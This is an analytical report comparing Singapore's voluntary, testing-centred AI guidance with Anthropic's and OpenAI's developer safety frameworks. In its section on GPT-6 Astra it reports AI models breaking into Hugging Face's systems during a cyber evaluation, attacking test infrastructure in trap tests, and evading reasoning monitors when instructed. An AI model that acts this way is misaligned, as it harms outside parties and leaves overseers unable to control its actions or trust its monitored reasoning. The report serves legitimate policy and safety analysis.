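# Singapore's testing-centred AI guidance and the safety frameworks of AI developers

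## Singapore's voluntary AI guidance and what developer safety frameworks contain

Singapore has no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Its government relies on voluntary guidance, free testing software, a young market of outside testers, and research agendas that it writes with experts from other countries. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies called developer safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and says what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed.

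Singapore's agencies advise other organisations, including many that only build applications on models someone else made. A developer's safety framework is about the developer itself and is, at its core, a set of promises. A newcomer could confuse the two because both began as voluntary and deal with some of the same risks.

### Who does what in Singapore

Several public bodies share Singapore's work on AI governance. *Singapore's Digital & AI Governance* (Yee, 2026), a survey for the law firm Duane Morris, describes this arrangement as intentional. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets national AI policy. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board under MDDI, writes most of the country's general AI guidance and develops technical tools. IMDA's not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains the open-source testing tools and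 runs the programmes for outside testing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) tests and evaluates AI models for safety risks and does related research.

The binding rules that apply to AI come from outside IMDA's framework. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) administers the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, which applies whenever an AI system handles personal data, from collection and training through to deployment. In March 2024 it issued guidelines on when a company may train a model on such data with consent and when it may rely on a statutory exception, such as the one for research. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, has written no AI-specific regulation, according to Yee, but covers AI in its ordinary supervision of technology risk, outsourcing and conduct. The Ministry of Law is responsible for generative AI in legal practice.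 A bank that offers its customers a chatbot therefore answers to MAS for its risk management and to the PDPC for the customers' data, but to no authority for departing from IMDA's framework as such.

### From the 2019 framework to the 2024 one

IMDA and the PDPC issued the first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. It advised organisations across sectors on internal governance, human oversight, risk management and communication with the people affected, and encouraged them to match their measures to the risk of each use. It addressed what Singapore's agencies now call traditional AI, meaning models that learn from historical data to make predictions. Standard examples are logistic regression and decision trees, which do not need thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In 2022 IMDA added AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit that organisations use to check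 their own systems against governance principles through process reviews and technical tests.

In June 2023 IMDA, the company Aicadium and the AI Verify Foundation published a discussion paper on the implications of generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, for trust and governance. The AI Verify Foundation's 2024 *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* builds on that paper. It distinguishes older risks that generative AI makes worse, such as bias and misuse, from newer ones, such as hallucination (confident false output), copyright infringement and value alignment. It covers nine dimensions, from accountability to AI for the public good. In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence.

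Singapore's discussion paper came out three months before Anthropic's first policy, when no developer had yet published a safety framework that Singapore could adopt or reject. At least one was available by the time Singapore released its 2024 framework.

An organisation that ignores voluntary guidance breaks no law. The foundation wrote in the executive summary of the 2024 framework that the text "requires" all key stakeholders to do their part, but there is no penalty for failing to do so. The guidance has only indirect force. Yee, a practitioner, observes that IMDA's frameworks and AI Verify increasingly serve as benchmarks in procurement, contracting and discussions with regulators. If a buyer writes AI Verify testing into a contract, the testing becomes an obligation to the buyer, though not to the state. Yee gives no figures for how often such clauses appear. IMDA has also mapped its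 frameworks onto foreign standards, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, so that multinationals can reuse the same compliance work in more than one country.

### Where developer frameworks came from

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces and the risks that worried the company most did not yet exist but could arrive quickly. Anthropic (2026) recounts that it therefore made conditional promises, known in the field as if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated capability level, for instance in biology that could help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), defining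 levels 2 and 3 in detail and deliberately leaving level 4 and above largely undefined.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar policy. The approach became something like an industry norm in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, as well as Mistral AI from Europe and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia. More organisations joined later, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Singapore's government also attended the summit and joined the Seoul Declaration, a separate text among governments (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries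 attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

Besides promising to publish a safety framework, each company agreed to set out the thresholds at which it would deem a risk intolerable unless mitigated, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had a framework of this type, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

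### The five elements

Taken apart, a complete framework has five elements:

1. A named dangerous capability, such as help with cyberattacks.
2. A threshold: the level of that capability at which extra measures are due.
3. A test that shows whether a model has crossed the threshold.
4. An action that follows if it has.
5. Someone accountable for taking the action.

The second element can be a risk threshold or a capability threshold. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is unacceptable, counting both likelihood and severity, while a capability threshold describes only what a model can do. Companies mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk thresholds, because they can test what a model does far more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic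 damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition specifies severity but not probability, and OpenAI works back from it to the capabilities that could cause such harm.

A policy with only some of the five elements can still be useful. For example, a company might test for a dangerous ability and publish the score without promising to do anything about the result. But an if-then commitment needs all five, and readers can look for the same elements in any other policy, including a government's.

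### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

The most recent case of a developer applying its framework is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, was in force at the time.

Cybersecurity is one of three capabilities that OpenAI tracks, along with biological and chemical capability and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under these criteria, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lower research tier and removed persuasion from the framework.

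The two thresholds are High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating them from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

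OpenAI tests its models in two stages. Automated evaluations come first, and their results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, which can call for slower and deeper work by human experts. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities, and the final determination rests on overall judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level.

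The evidence in the September post varies in strength. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this public benchmark tests whether a model can build exploits from known vulnerabilities, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. It therefore built a private set of 20 more recent high-severity flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities in the process. The expert-led assessments are stronger evidence. In them, Astra built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an unprivileged user to full control. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, however,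 and these results cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI used its judgement to decide whether they met the threshold, as its framework allows, and chose the more cautious answer.

The action the framework requires is the hardest part to match to events. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's pauses were narrower. It had already paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after an incident in July in which other OpenAI models, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August it paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Smaller-scale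 work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra both Critical and safe enough to release, and it released the model on 3 September.

Whether this honoured the commitment depends on how one reads "until". OpenAI could argue that it specified the stricter controls on the day it paused whatever fell short of them, so no general halt was ever due. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra. The September post states that the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing such exploits, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes unprompted,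 but it gives no pass mark for either. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not what figure would have been too low.

The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Part of the protection is software that monitors the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning reveals, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors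 when testers told it to. OpenAI found this mostly under instruction and found Astra less likely overall to break safety restrictions, so the result is a warning about the monitoring but does not show that the safeguards as a whole had failed.

The fifth element, accountability, is internal to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may bring in outside evaluators where it thinks a deployment warrants them, but these evaluators do not make the decisions.

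Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) revisits an earlier dispute that illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Outside safety experts claimed that the company had skipped safeguards its framework required against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction, which it said the model had not shown. The framework's text gives each side some support, and no outside body is responsible for settling the question. The framework mentions autonomy in its description of the risk, but its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment in large-scale internal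 use without that condition. Fortune adds that the models in the July incident reportedly ran independently for days, which would seem to meet the requirement for autonomy even on OpenAI's reading.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic, which invented the if-then framework, has since loosened what it commits to do when the "if" condition is met. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, which most readers had taken as a pledge to pause.

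According to Williams and Freund, the pledge had an escape clause from the first version, but it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading towards global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

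Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. First, if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Second, its models had come close to thresholds, but testing could not establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are out by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also judged that some of the safeguards it had tentatively planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company acting alone, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped.

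Williams and Freund add that the old design gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that on 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while conceding that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. I know of no evidence that the determination led to the change, and Anthropic's stated reasons are enough to explain it. Still, the timing does not ease the concern about incentives, and a company that sets its own thresholds can also move them as its models approach them.

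The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It still sets thresholds for four capabilities: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattack, the capability over which OpenAI held back Astra. Anthropic now asks what a developer would have to argue to show that the risk is contained, instead of using a fixed list of tests and controls.

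Anthropic's policy now splits the action into two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic does not commit to doing on its own. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations, both involving models capable of something close to fully automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. In other situations, it is free to pause but has not promised to.

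In exchange, Anthropic committed to disclose more. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and it publicly grades its progress on those goals. A Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, and a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured. They note that Anthropic still largely grades its own work, and they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the disclosure.

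OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. It is therefore fairer to compare Singapore's guidance with conditional promises that developers largely enforce themselves than with the unconditional pause that many people read into the 2023 policy.

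California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with these rules. OpenAI (2026) published its own in May and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Singapore has no AI statute and no equivalent requirement.

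## What the 2024 framework for generative AI asks for and says about thresholds

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI on 30 May 2024. Of Singapore's general guidance from those years, it comes closest in subject to the developers' safety frameworks, since it deals with the makers of large models as well as the firms that build on them. It runs to 35 pages, and the AI Verify Foundation arranges the advice under nine "dimensions":

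1. Accountability: who answers to end-users.
2. Data: the quality of training data, and the use of personal and copyright material.
3. Trusted development and deployment: safety practices, disclosure and evaluation.
4. Incident reporting.
5. Testing and assurance by third parties.
6. Security: attacks on the models themselves.
7. Content provenance: ways to show where a text or image came from.
8. Safety and alignment research.
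9. AI for the public good: access, public services, skills and sustainability.

Most of the advice is tentative, and much of it is for governments. In Data Protection Report's *Singapore proposes governance framework for generative AI* (2024), lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright called the January draft more of a discussion paper because it prescribed no specific practices for organisations to adopt. The final text is a little fuller, but the description still fits most of it. The AI Verify Foundation presents the framework as a first step towards more detailed guidelines under each dimension, so the drafters may have postponed the topics it leaves out rather than rejected them.

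### Disclosure on the model of a food label

The third dimension begins with a complaint about secrecy. Developers publish too little about how they make their models trustworthy, the drafters write, and even models advertised as open-source can come without the training method or the datasets. Their remedy is a standard disclosure, comparable to the label on packaged food, which a company could read before it builds on a model. The label would have seven items:

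- Data used: the types of training data and how the developer processed them.
- Training infrastructure: what the developer trained the model on and, where possible, the estimated environmental impact.
- Evaluation results: an overview of the evaluations and their key results.
- Mitigations and safety measures: for example, correcting bias or preventing leaks of sensitive data.
- Risks and limitations: the known risks and what the developer is doing about them.
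- Intended use: a clear statement of what the model is for.
- User data protection: how the developer will use and protect users' data.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to summarise patient notes. It could learn from the labels what each developer intended its model for and what would happen to the notes it uploads. The framework asks for an overview of whatever evaluations the developer did but does not specify any tests for the label, so the hospital could compare the results only if both developers had run similar tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a cyberattack could truthfully fill in all seven items on the label.

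The label also has no minimum result, so it would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model. It gives buyers information and leaves the decision to them, whereas a threshold in OpenAI's framework requires OpenAI itself to act on certain results. A company can do both by publishing its results and binding itself to act on them.

The framework leaves open who would standardise the label. Industry could agree on a baseline, or governments and third parties could help to develop one. The framework also lets developers adjust the level of detail to protect proprietary information, and it warns against disclosures that would help bad actors game the system. Developers of customised or advanced models "can consider" disclosing more than the baseline.

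### Testing and its admitted limits

The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI describes two main ways to evaluate a generative model. In benchmarking, a tester puts a fixed set of questions to the model and scores its answers. In red teaming, people act as hostile users and try to make the model misbehave. The AI Verify Foundation concedes that both "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. Evaluations focus mostly on a model's front-end performance and less on its "back-end safety", a term the framework does not define. There are few tools for evaluating models that handle several media, and few tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers often have to tailor their tests to one model, which makes results hard to compare.

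The shortage of dangerous-capability tests matters most here, because nobody can apply a capability threshold without a way to tell whether a model has crossed it. Singapore may have thought thresholds premature for this reason, though the framework does not say so, and OpenAI had published thresholds in December 2023 despite the same difficulty. Still, the worry was reasonable, and two years later Anthropic gave much the same reason for loosening its own policy.

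The framework suggests a standardised approach to evaluation. This could include a baseline set of "required" safety tests, developed in consultation with policymakers, and shared resources such as written best practices for red teams. The framework is voluntary, however, and does not name anyone who would impose the tests or give a score that a model must reach. As a starting point, it draws on an October 2023 paper, *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, to list robustness, factuality, bias, toxicity and data governance. None of these is a test of whether a model could enable severe harm. Individual sectors could add their own tests, such as strict accuracy thresholds for medical diagnosis.

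*Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, which the National University of Singapore's law faculty published after the consultation closed in March 2024, ranks Singapore's regime for evaluating AI among the most developed and technically detailed in the world. That may well be right, but a regime can cover fairness and accuracy in detail and still have little on catastrophic misuse.

The framework divides its fifth dimension, testing by outsiders, into "how to test" and "who to test". The first heading calls for a reliable and consistent method and a defined scope that complements the developer's internal testing. In the near term, the framework expects outside testers to use the same benchmarks as the developers. An outside tester could then confirm that a developer had reported its score honestly, but the test would still have every weakness of the benchmark. Later, common tools would make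 it easier to test different models in the same way, and international standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE could codify the more mature methods. The framework proposes starting with robustness and fairness as the scope.

"Who to test" is about finding testers independent of the developer. The framework calls for industry bodies and governments to build up a pool of qualified testers and eventually accredit them, as happens in finance. BSA (2024), a trade association of business-software companies, had argued in the consultation against requiring outside tests. It wrote that a team of employees separate from the one that built the system can find and reduce risks without exposing trade secrets, and would probably be more effective than outside testers. Insiders may be better at finding faults, since they know more and see more. But under the framework, outside testing is also meant to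 give end-users a reason for trust, which a company's own employees can hardly provide.

### Who is responsible, and which incidents to report

The framework's approach to accountability is based on a practice from cloud computing. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services set out which protections they supply for the underlying infrastructure and which their customers must supply for the applications they run on it. The framework would similarly divide responsibility for AI among model developers, deployers and cloud providers, according to how much control each has. The division would vary with the type of model. A deployer can usually only send requests to a closed model, but it can download an open-weights model and run and alter it on its own machines. The framework asks deployers to download open-weights models from reputable platforms, in case someone has tampered with them. It expects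 model developers to lead in working out the rest, and a footnote says that the details "are key" and will have to come gradually.

BSA agreed that developers should lead but disagreed that they should carry most of the responsibility, because the deployer knows how it uses the model. If a deployer uses a model for high-risk work that the model was not designed for, BSA would make the deployer responsible for managing the risk. This is sensible for a lender that uses a general chatbot to decide on loans. It is less convincing for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because that danger is present in every application that uses the model and does not block it.

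The 2024 framework's approach to accountability is also limited because it focuses on the responsibility of companies along the chain to end-users. In the cases that developer safety frameworks are meant to address, the end-user may be the attacker, and the people harmed may never have used the product. The AI Verify Foundation does mention risks with a disproportionate impact on society as a whole, which may emerge only once people use the technology. It suggests considering changes to the law so that people can obtain redress more easily, with no-fault insurance as a possible safety net. These measures would compensate people after the harm, whereas those in a developer's framework are meant to prevent it.

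Under incident reporting, the fourth dimension, AI developers should let outsiders report safety flaws before they cause harm, as software companies do. Industry practice typically gives those companies 90 days to fix a reported flaw. After an incident, the developer may have to notify the public and the government, depending on the impact and on how far AI was involved. The framework calls it "key" to define "severe AI incidents" or set a materiality threshold (a level of seriousness below which no formal report is due), but it does not set one.

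The framework cites the EU AI Act as an example of rules on incident reporting. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include a death, serious damage to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked IMDA to remove the reference to the Act from the draft, arguing that the Act's effects were still unknown and that 15 days was too short to investigate an incident properly. IMDA kept the reference in the final text, though Singapore did not adopt a similar rule.

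### The passage on "model risk thresholds"

The two sentences that bear most directly on capability thresholds are easy to miss. They come at the end of the pages on disclosure, after the seven items and the remarks on proprietary information. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024), a law firm client alert, reports only the first. Another client alert, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, omits both.

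The AI Verify Foundation writes that governments will need greater transparency about models that pose potentially high risks, such as advanced models with national security or societal implications. It concludes that there is "space for policymakers to define the model risk thresholds" beyond which models would come under extra oversight.

The second sentence has the basic form of an if-then commitment, in which a model that exceeds some level of risk gets more oversight. But all five elements of a complete framework are either missing or left unspecified.

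The framework does not name any dangerous capability. "National security implications" could come from help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a tester would look for the two in quite different ways. The framework also does not set a threshold level or specify what the level would measure. "Model risk thresholds" sounds like a limit on expected harm, but it could equally mean a limit on what a model can do, or on a rough proxy such as the computing power used to train it. The framework attaches no test to the thresholds, and further down the same page it says that tests for dangerous capabilities are lacking.

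The "additional oversight measures" could range from filling in a form to holding a licence. The only measure the framework mentions nearby is transparency to government, and it does not mention delaying a model, restricting access to it or protecting it from theft. In Singapore, "policymakers" could mean MDDI, IMDA or a sectoral regulator such as MAS, and the framework neither assigns the task to any of them nor sets a date for it.

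OpenAI's framework is far more specific than the thresholds passage in Singapore's. OpenAI made a written promise to halt development, so people can argue about whether it kept that promise in its handling of GPT-6 Astra. Singapore's passage is too vague for anyone to accuse the government or a developer of violating it.

The idea is still more demanding than a developer's framework in one respect, because governments would define the thresholds, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI set their own. That could reduce the incentive problem that Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy, but only once a government had defined the thresholds and obtained enough information to apply them.

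Linklaters gave this part of the framework more weight than other law firms did. Its paper *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024* treats the call for more transparency to government, along with the passages on incident reporting and updating existing laws, as possible signs of a shift from voluntary guidance to binding law, though it adds that it remains to be seen whether Singapore will go that way. This was a fair reading, since the framework discusses oversight and legal duties at several points, but Singapore has not passed a general AI statute since.

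### Dangerous abilities as a research topic

The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI does name two dangerous abilities in its dimension on research, thirteen pages after the thresholds passage. One is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines and keeps itself running without human help. The other is long-horizon planning, which means pursuing a goal through many steps over a long time. The AI Verify Foundation wants researchers to test trained models for emergent capabilities to detect such abilities early.

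This is the closest the framework comes to the first element of an if-then commitment. But the two abilities appear as examples within a research field, next to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to find the source of problematic behaviour. The framework does not say what a developer should do if a test showed that a model could replicate autonomously, and it does not refer back to the model risk thresholds. A single line could have connected the two passages. For example, asking developers to notify the government of any model that can replicate itself would have been a rudimentary if-then rule.

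A threshold for long-horizon planning would have needed more work, because the same ability makes AI agents useful. It would have to specify the length of the plan, the setting and the level of success. The framework does not mention help with biological or chemical weapons, although OpenAI and Anthropic both had thresholds for it. Its security pages cover attacks on AI models but not models that could attack other systems.

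The 2024 framework puts these abilities under research because of gaps it sees in the science. The main method for making models behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human judgements of its answers. The framework notes that this method has limitations, that existing large models lack interpretability, and that AI companies do most of the research on alignment. It therefore calls for governments to map the research directions, agree on priorities and share scarce talent across borders, so that safety and evaluation methods are ready "ahead of time". It cites the Digital Trust Centre, which IMDA and the National Research Foundation set up in June 2022 with an initial S$50 million, as Singapore's contribution.

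There is a good case for developing reliable tests before setting thresholds, since a badly measured threshold can give false comfort. But models keep improving while the research goes on, and a government that waits for reliable tests has no agreed response if a dangerous model arrives first. The 2024 framework acknowledges the first of these problems, saying that human capacity to control generative AI must keep pace with the risks. It proposes nothing for the interim, except perhaps the thresholds that policymakers have space to define.

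### From the January draft to the final text

IMDA and the foundation published their draft on 16 January 2024 and took comments until 15 March. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, was in Davos for the World Economic Forum when she described the draft as part of Singapore's contribution to the global conversation, according to The Star's *Singapore seeks international feedback on new governance framework for generative AI* (2024). The draft's main text is still available in an online archive of AI laws and policies as AGORA's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), and the May text differs from it mostly in small ways.

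| Passage | Draft, January 2024 | Final text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk thresholds | Policymakers have "space" to define them | Identical wording |
| Disclosure label | Seven items | The same seven, now a baseline for all models; developers of advanced models can consider disclosing more |
| Evaluation | Possible baseline of required safety tests | The same, plus shared resources and customised tests for models with niche capabilities |
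| Outside testing | A reliable and consistent method | The same, plus a defined scope "to complement internal testing" |
| Incident reporting | "Severe AI incidents" need a definition | The same, plus continuous monitoring and consistency with existing reporting rules |
| Security | Mentions attackers who extract model weights | No mention of stolen weights |
| Catastrophic risks | Mentioned without a time | "Future catastrophic risks", alongside present ones such as bias |

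The thresholds passage did not change during the consultation. It dates from January, so it cannot be a response to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May. IMDA released the final text that same month without mentioning the commitments, which may be because it was too late to add them. The timing does not explain why the framework also omits the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023, even though it cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI gives feedback according to rules that people have written.

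After the change in the security pages, the final text has no advice on protecting weights from theft, which was one of the safeguards Anthropic had promised in 2023. This removes an overlap with the developers' frameworks, but it may be only a correction. The draft had linked the theft of weights to prompt attacks, in which someone manipulates a model through the text it receives, and thieves would be more likely to take weights by breaking into the computers that store them. The drafters may have put "future" before "catastrophic risks" to make room for present harms, or to signal that catastrophe was not yet a concern.

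Some changes match what trade associations had asked for. BSA wanted the dimension on testing to include internal testing, and the final text does. CCIA complained that the draft gave end-users no accountability, and a footnote in the final text states that they have separate responsibilities, such as abiding by the terms of use. CCIA also wanted IMDA to drop the advice about reputable platforms, arguing that IMDA might end up having to judge between models from rival countries, but IMDA kept the advice.

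CCIA also made two requests that would have brought the framework closer to a developer's policy. First, it wanted any obligation to red-team to cover only frontier models, as in the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments defined frontier models as models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. CCIA wanted to spare other developers the cost, but its proposal would have created a threshold of sorts, based on general power rather than any particular danger. Second, it asked IMDA to consult other agencies and specify the risks and harms that developers should test for. It argued that most technology firms lack experts in biology and chemistry, while governments probably have them. CCIA made this second request on the condition that companies would not be liable where the government had given no clear guidance.

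IMDA adopted neither proposal. An industry body had asked the government for a list of dangers to test for, which is the first element of a safety framework, and the government left it out. BSA argued instead that the risks of AI depend on how it is used and that governance should concentrate on high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, credit or housing. On that view, a threshold for the model itself makes little sense. Neither association commented on the thresholds passage, and CCIA's detailed comments skipped the dimension that contains it.

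*On the Cutting Edge* (2024), an update from the law firm Rajah & Tann, says that the feedback came from local and international companies, technology multinationals, audit firms and government agencies, and that the final text incorporates it. In its acknowledgements, the AI Verify Foundation thanks OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. It also thanks the US Department of Commerce, associations of copyright owners, 19 individuals and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

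The list is evidence that IMDA consulted widely and that some of the people it heard from knew the developers' frameworks at first hand, but not that any of them influenced the text. The acknowledgements do not record what each contributor proposed. Even where a change matches a published request, as with internal testing, others may have asked for the same thing or the drafters may have thought of it themselves. The thresholds passage has no changes to attribute to anyone.

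## How the AI Verify and Moonshot tests work

Singapore had working test software before it published the 2024 framework. AI Verify, from 2022, tests traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. Project Moonshot, from 2024, tests large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, and the applications that companies build on them. The Starter Kit, the newest of the three, is a manual that explains which tests to run on such an application and how to read the results. All three are free and voluntary.

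### AI Verify's checklist and technical tests

AI Verify's process reviews follow a checklist that covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth and well-being. For each principle, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and evidence that the organisation carried out those processes. One outcome under transparency is that people affected by the system receive accessible information about its purpose, limits and risks. The organisation can work towards this by writing an internal policy on communicating with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. A reviewer can use the document to confirm that the policy exists, but not that any customer understood the information.

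The current version has 106 checks, including 17 on safety and 15 on transparency but only one on explainability. A company can work through them itself or bring in an outside auditor.

The technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. The user supplies a model file and test data, and the software feeds inputs to the model and records the outputs without examining the model's internal workings. The software accepts models that work on tables or images, according to *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the AI Verify Foundation's documentation for version 2.0 of the toolkit.

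To test fairness, the software compares a model's errors across groups. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 10% of the men who would have repaid a loan and 15% of the women. That five-point gap is a difference in false negative rates, one of eight comparisons the software offers. The bank has to choose among them because, if the groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot produce equal results for both groups on all eight.

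The explainability tests estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to a prediction. One of them uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The software treats the inputs as the players. It calculates how much the prediction changes when it adds income to different combinations of the other inputs, then averages the changes. For robustness, the software measures the model's accuracy on the original test data and on an altered copy. It can blur images, for example, and for tables it uses an algorithm that searches for small changes that change the model's answer.

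The results go into a report together with the checklist. According to the AI Verify Foundation, users can design the report themselves or pick a template, and their choice determines which tests and checks the software requires. The report summarises how far the system aligns with the framework. It has no pass mark, because the documentation sets no minimum number of completed checks and no maximum acceptable gap between groups. This is consistent with an early primer, in which the AI Verify Foundation (2023) wrote that the toolkit verifies the "claimed performance" of AI systems. If the bank claims that its gap is below six points, AI Verify can confirm the claim, but the bank, its customers and its regulator have to decide whether six points is fair.

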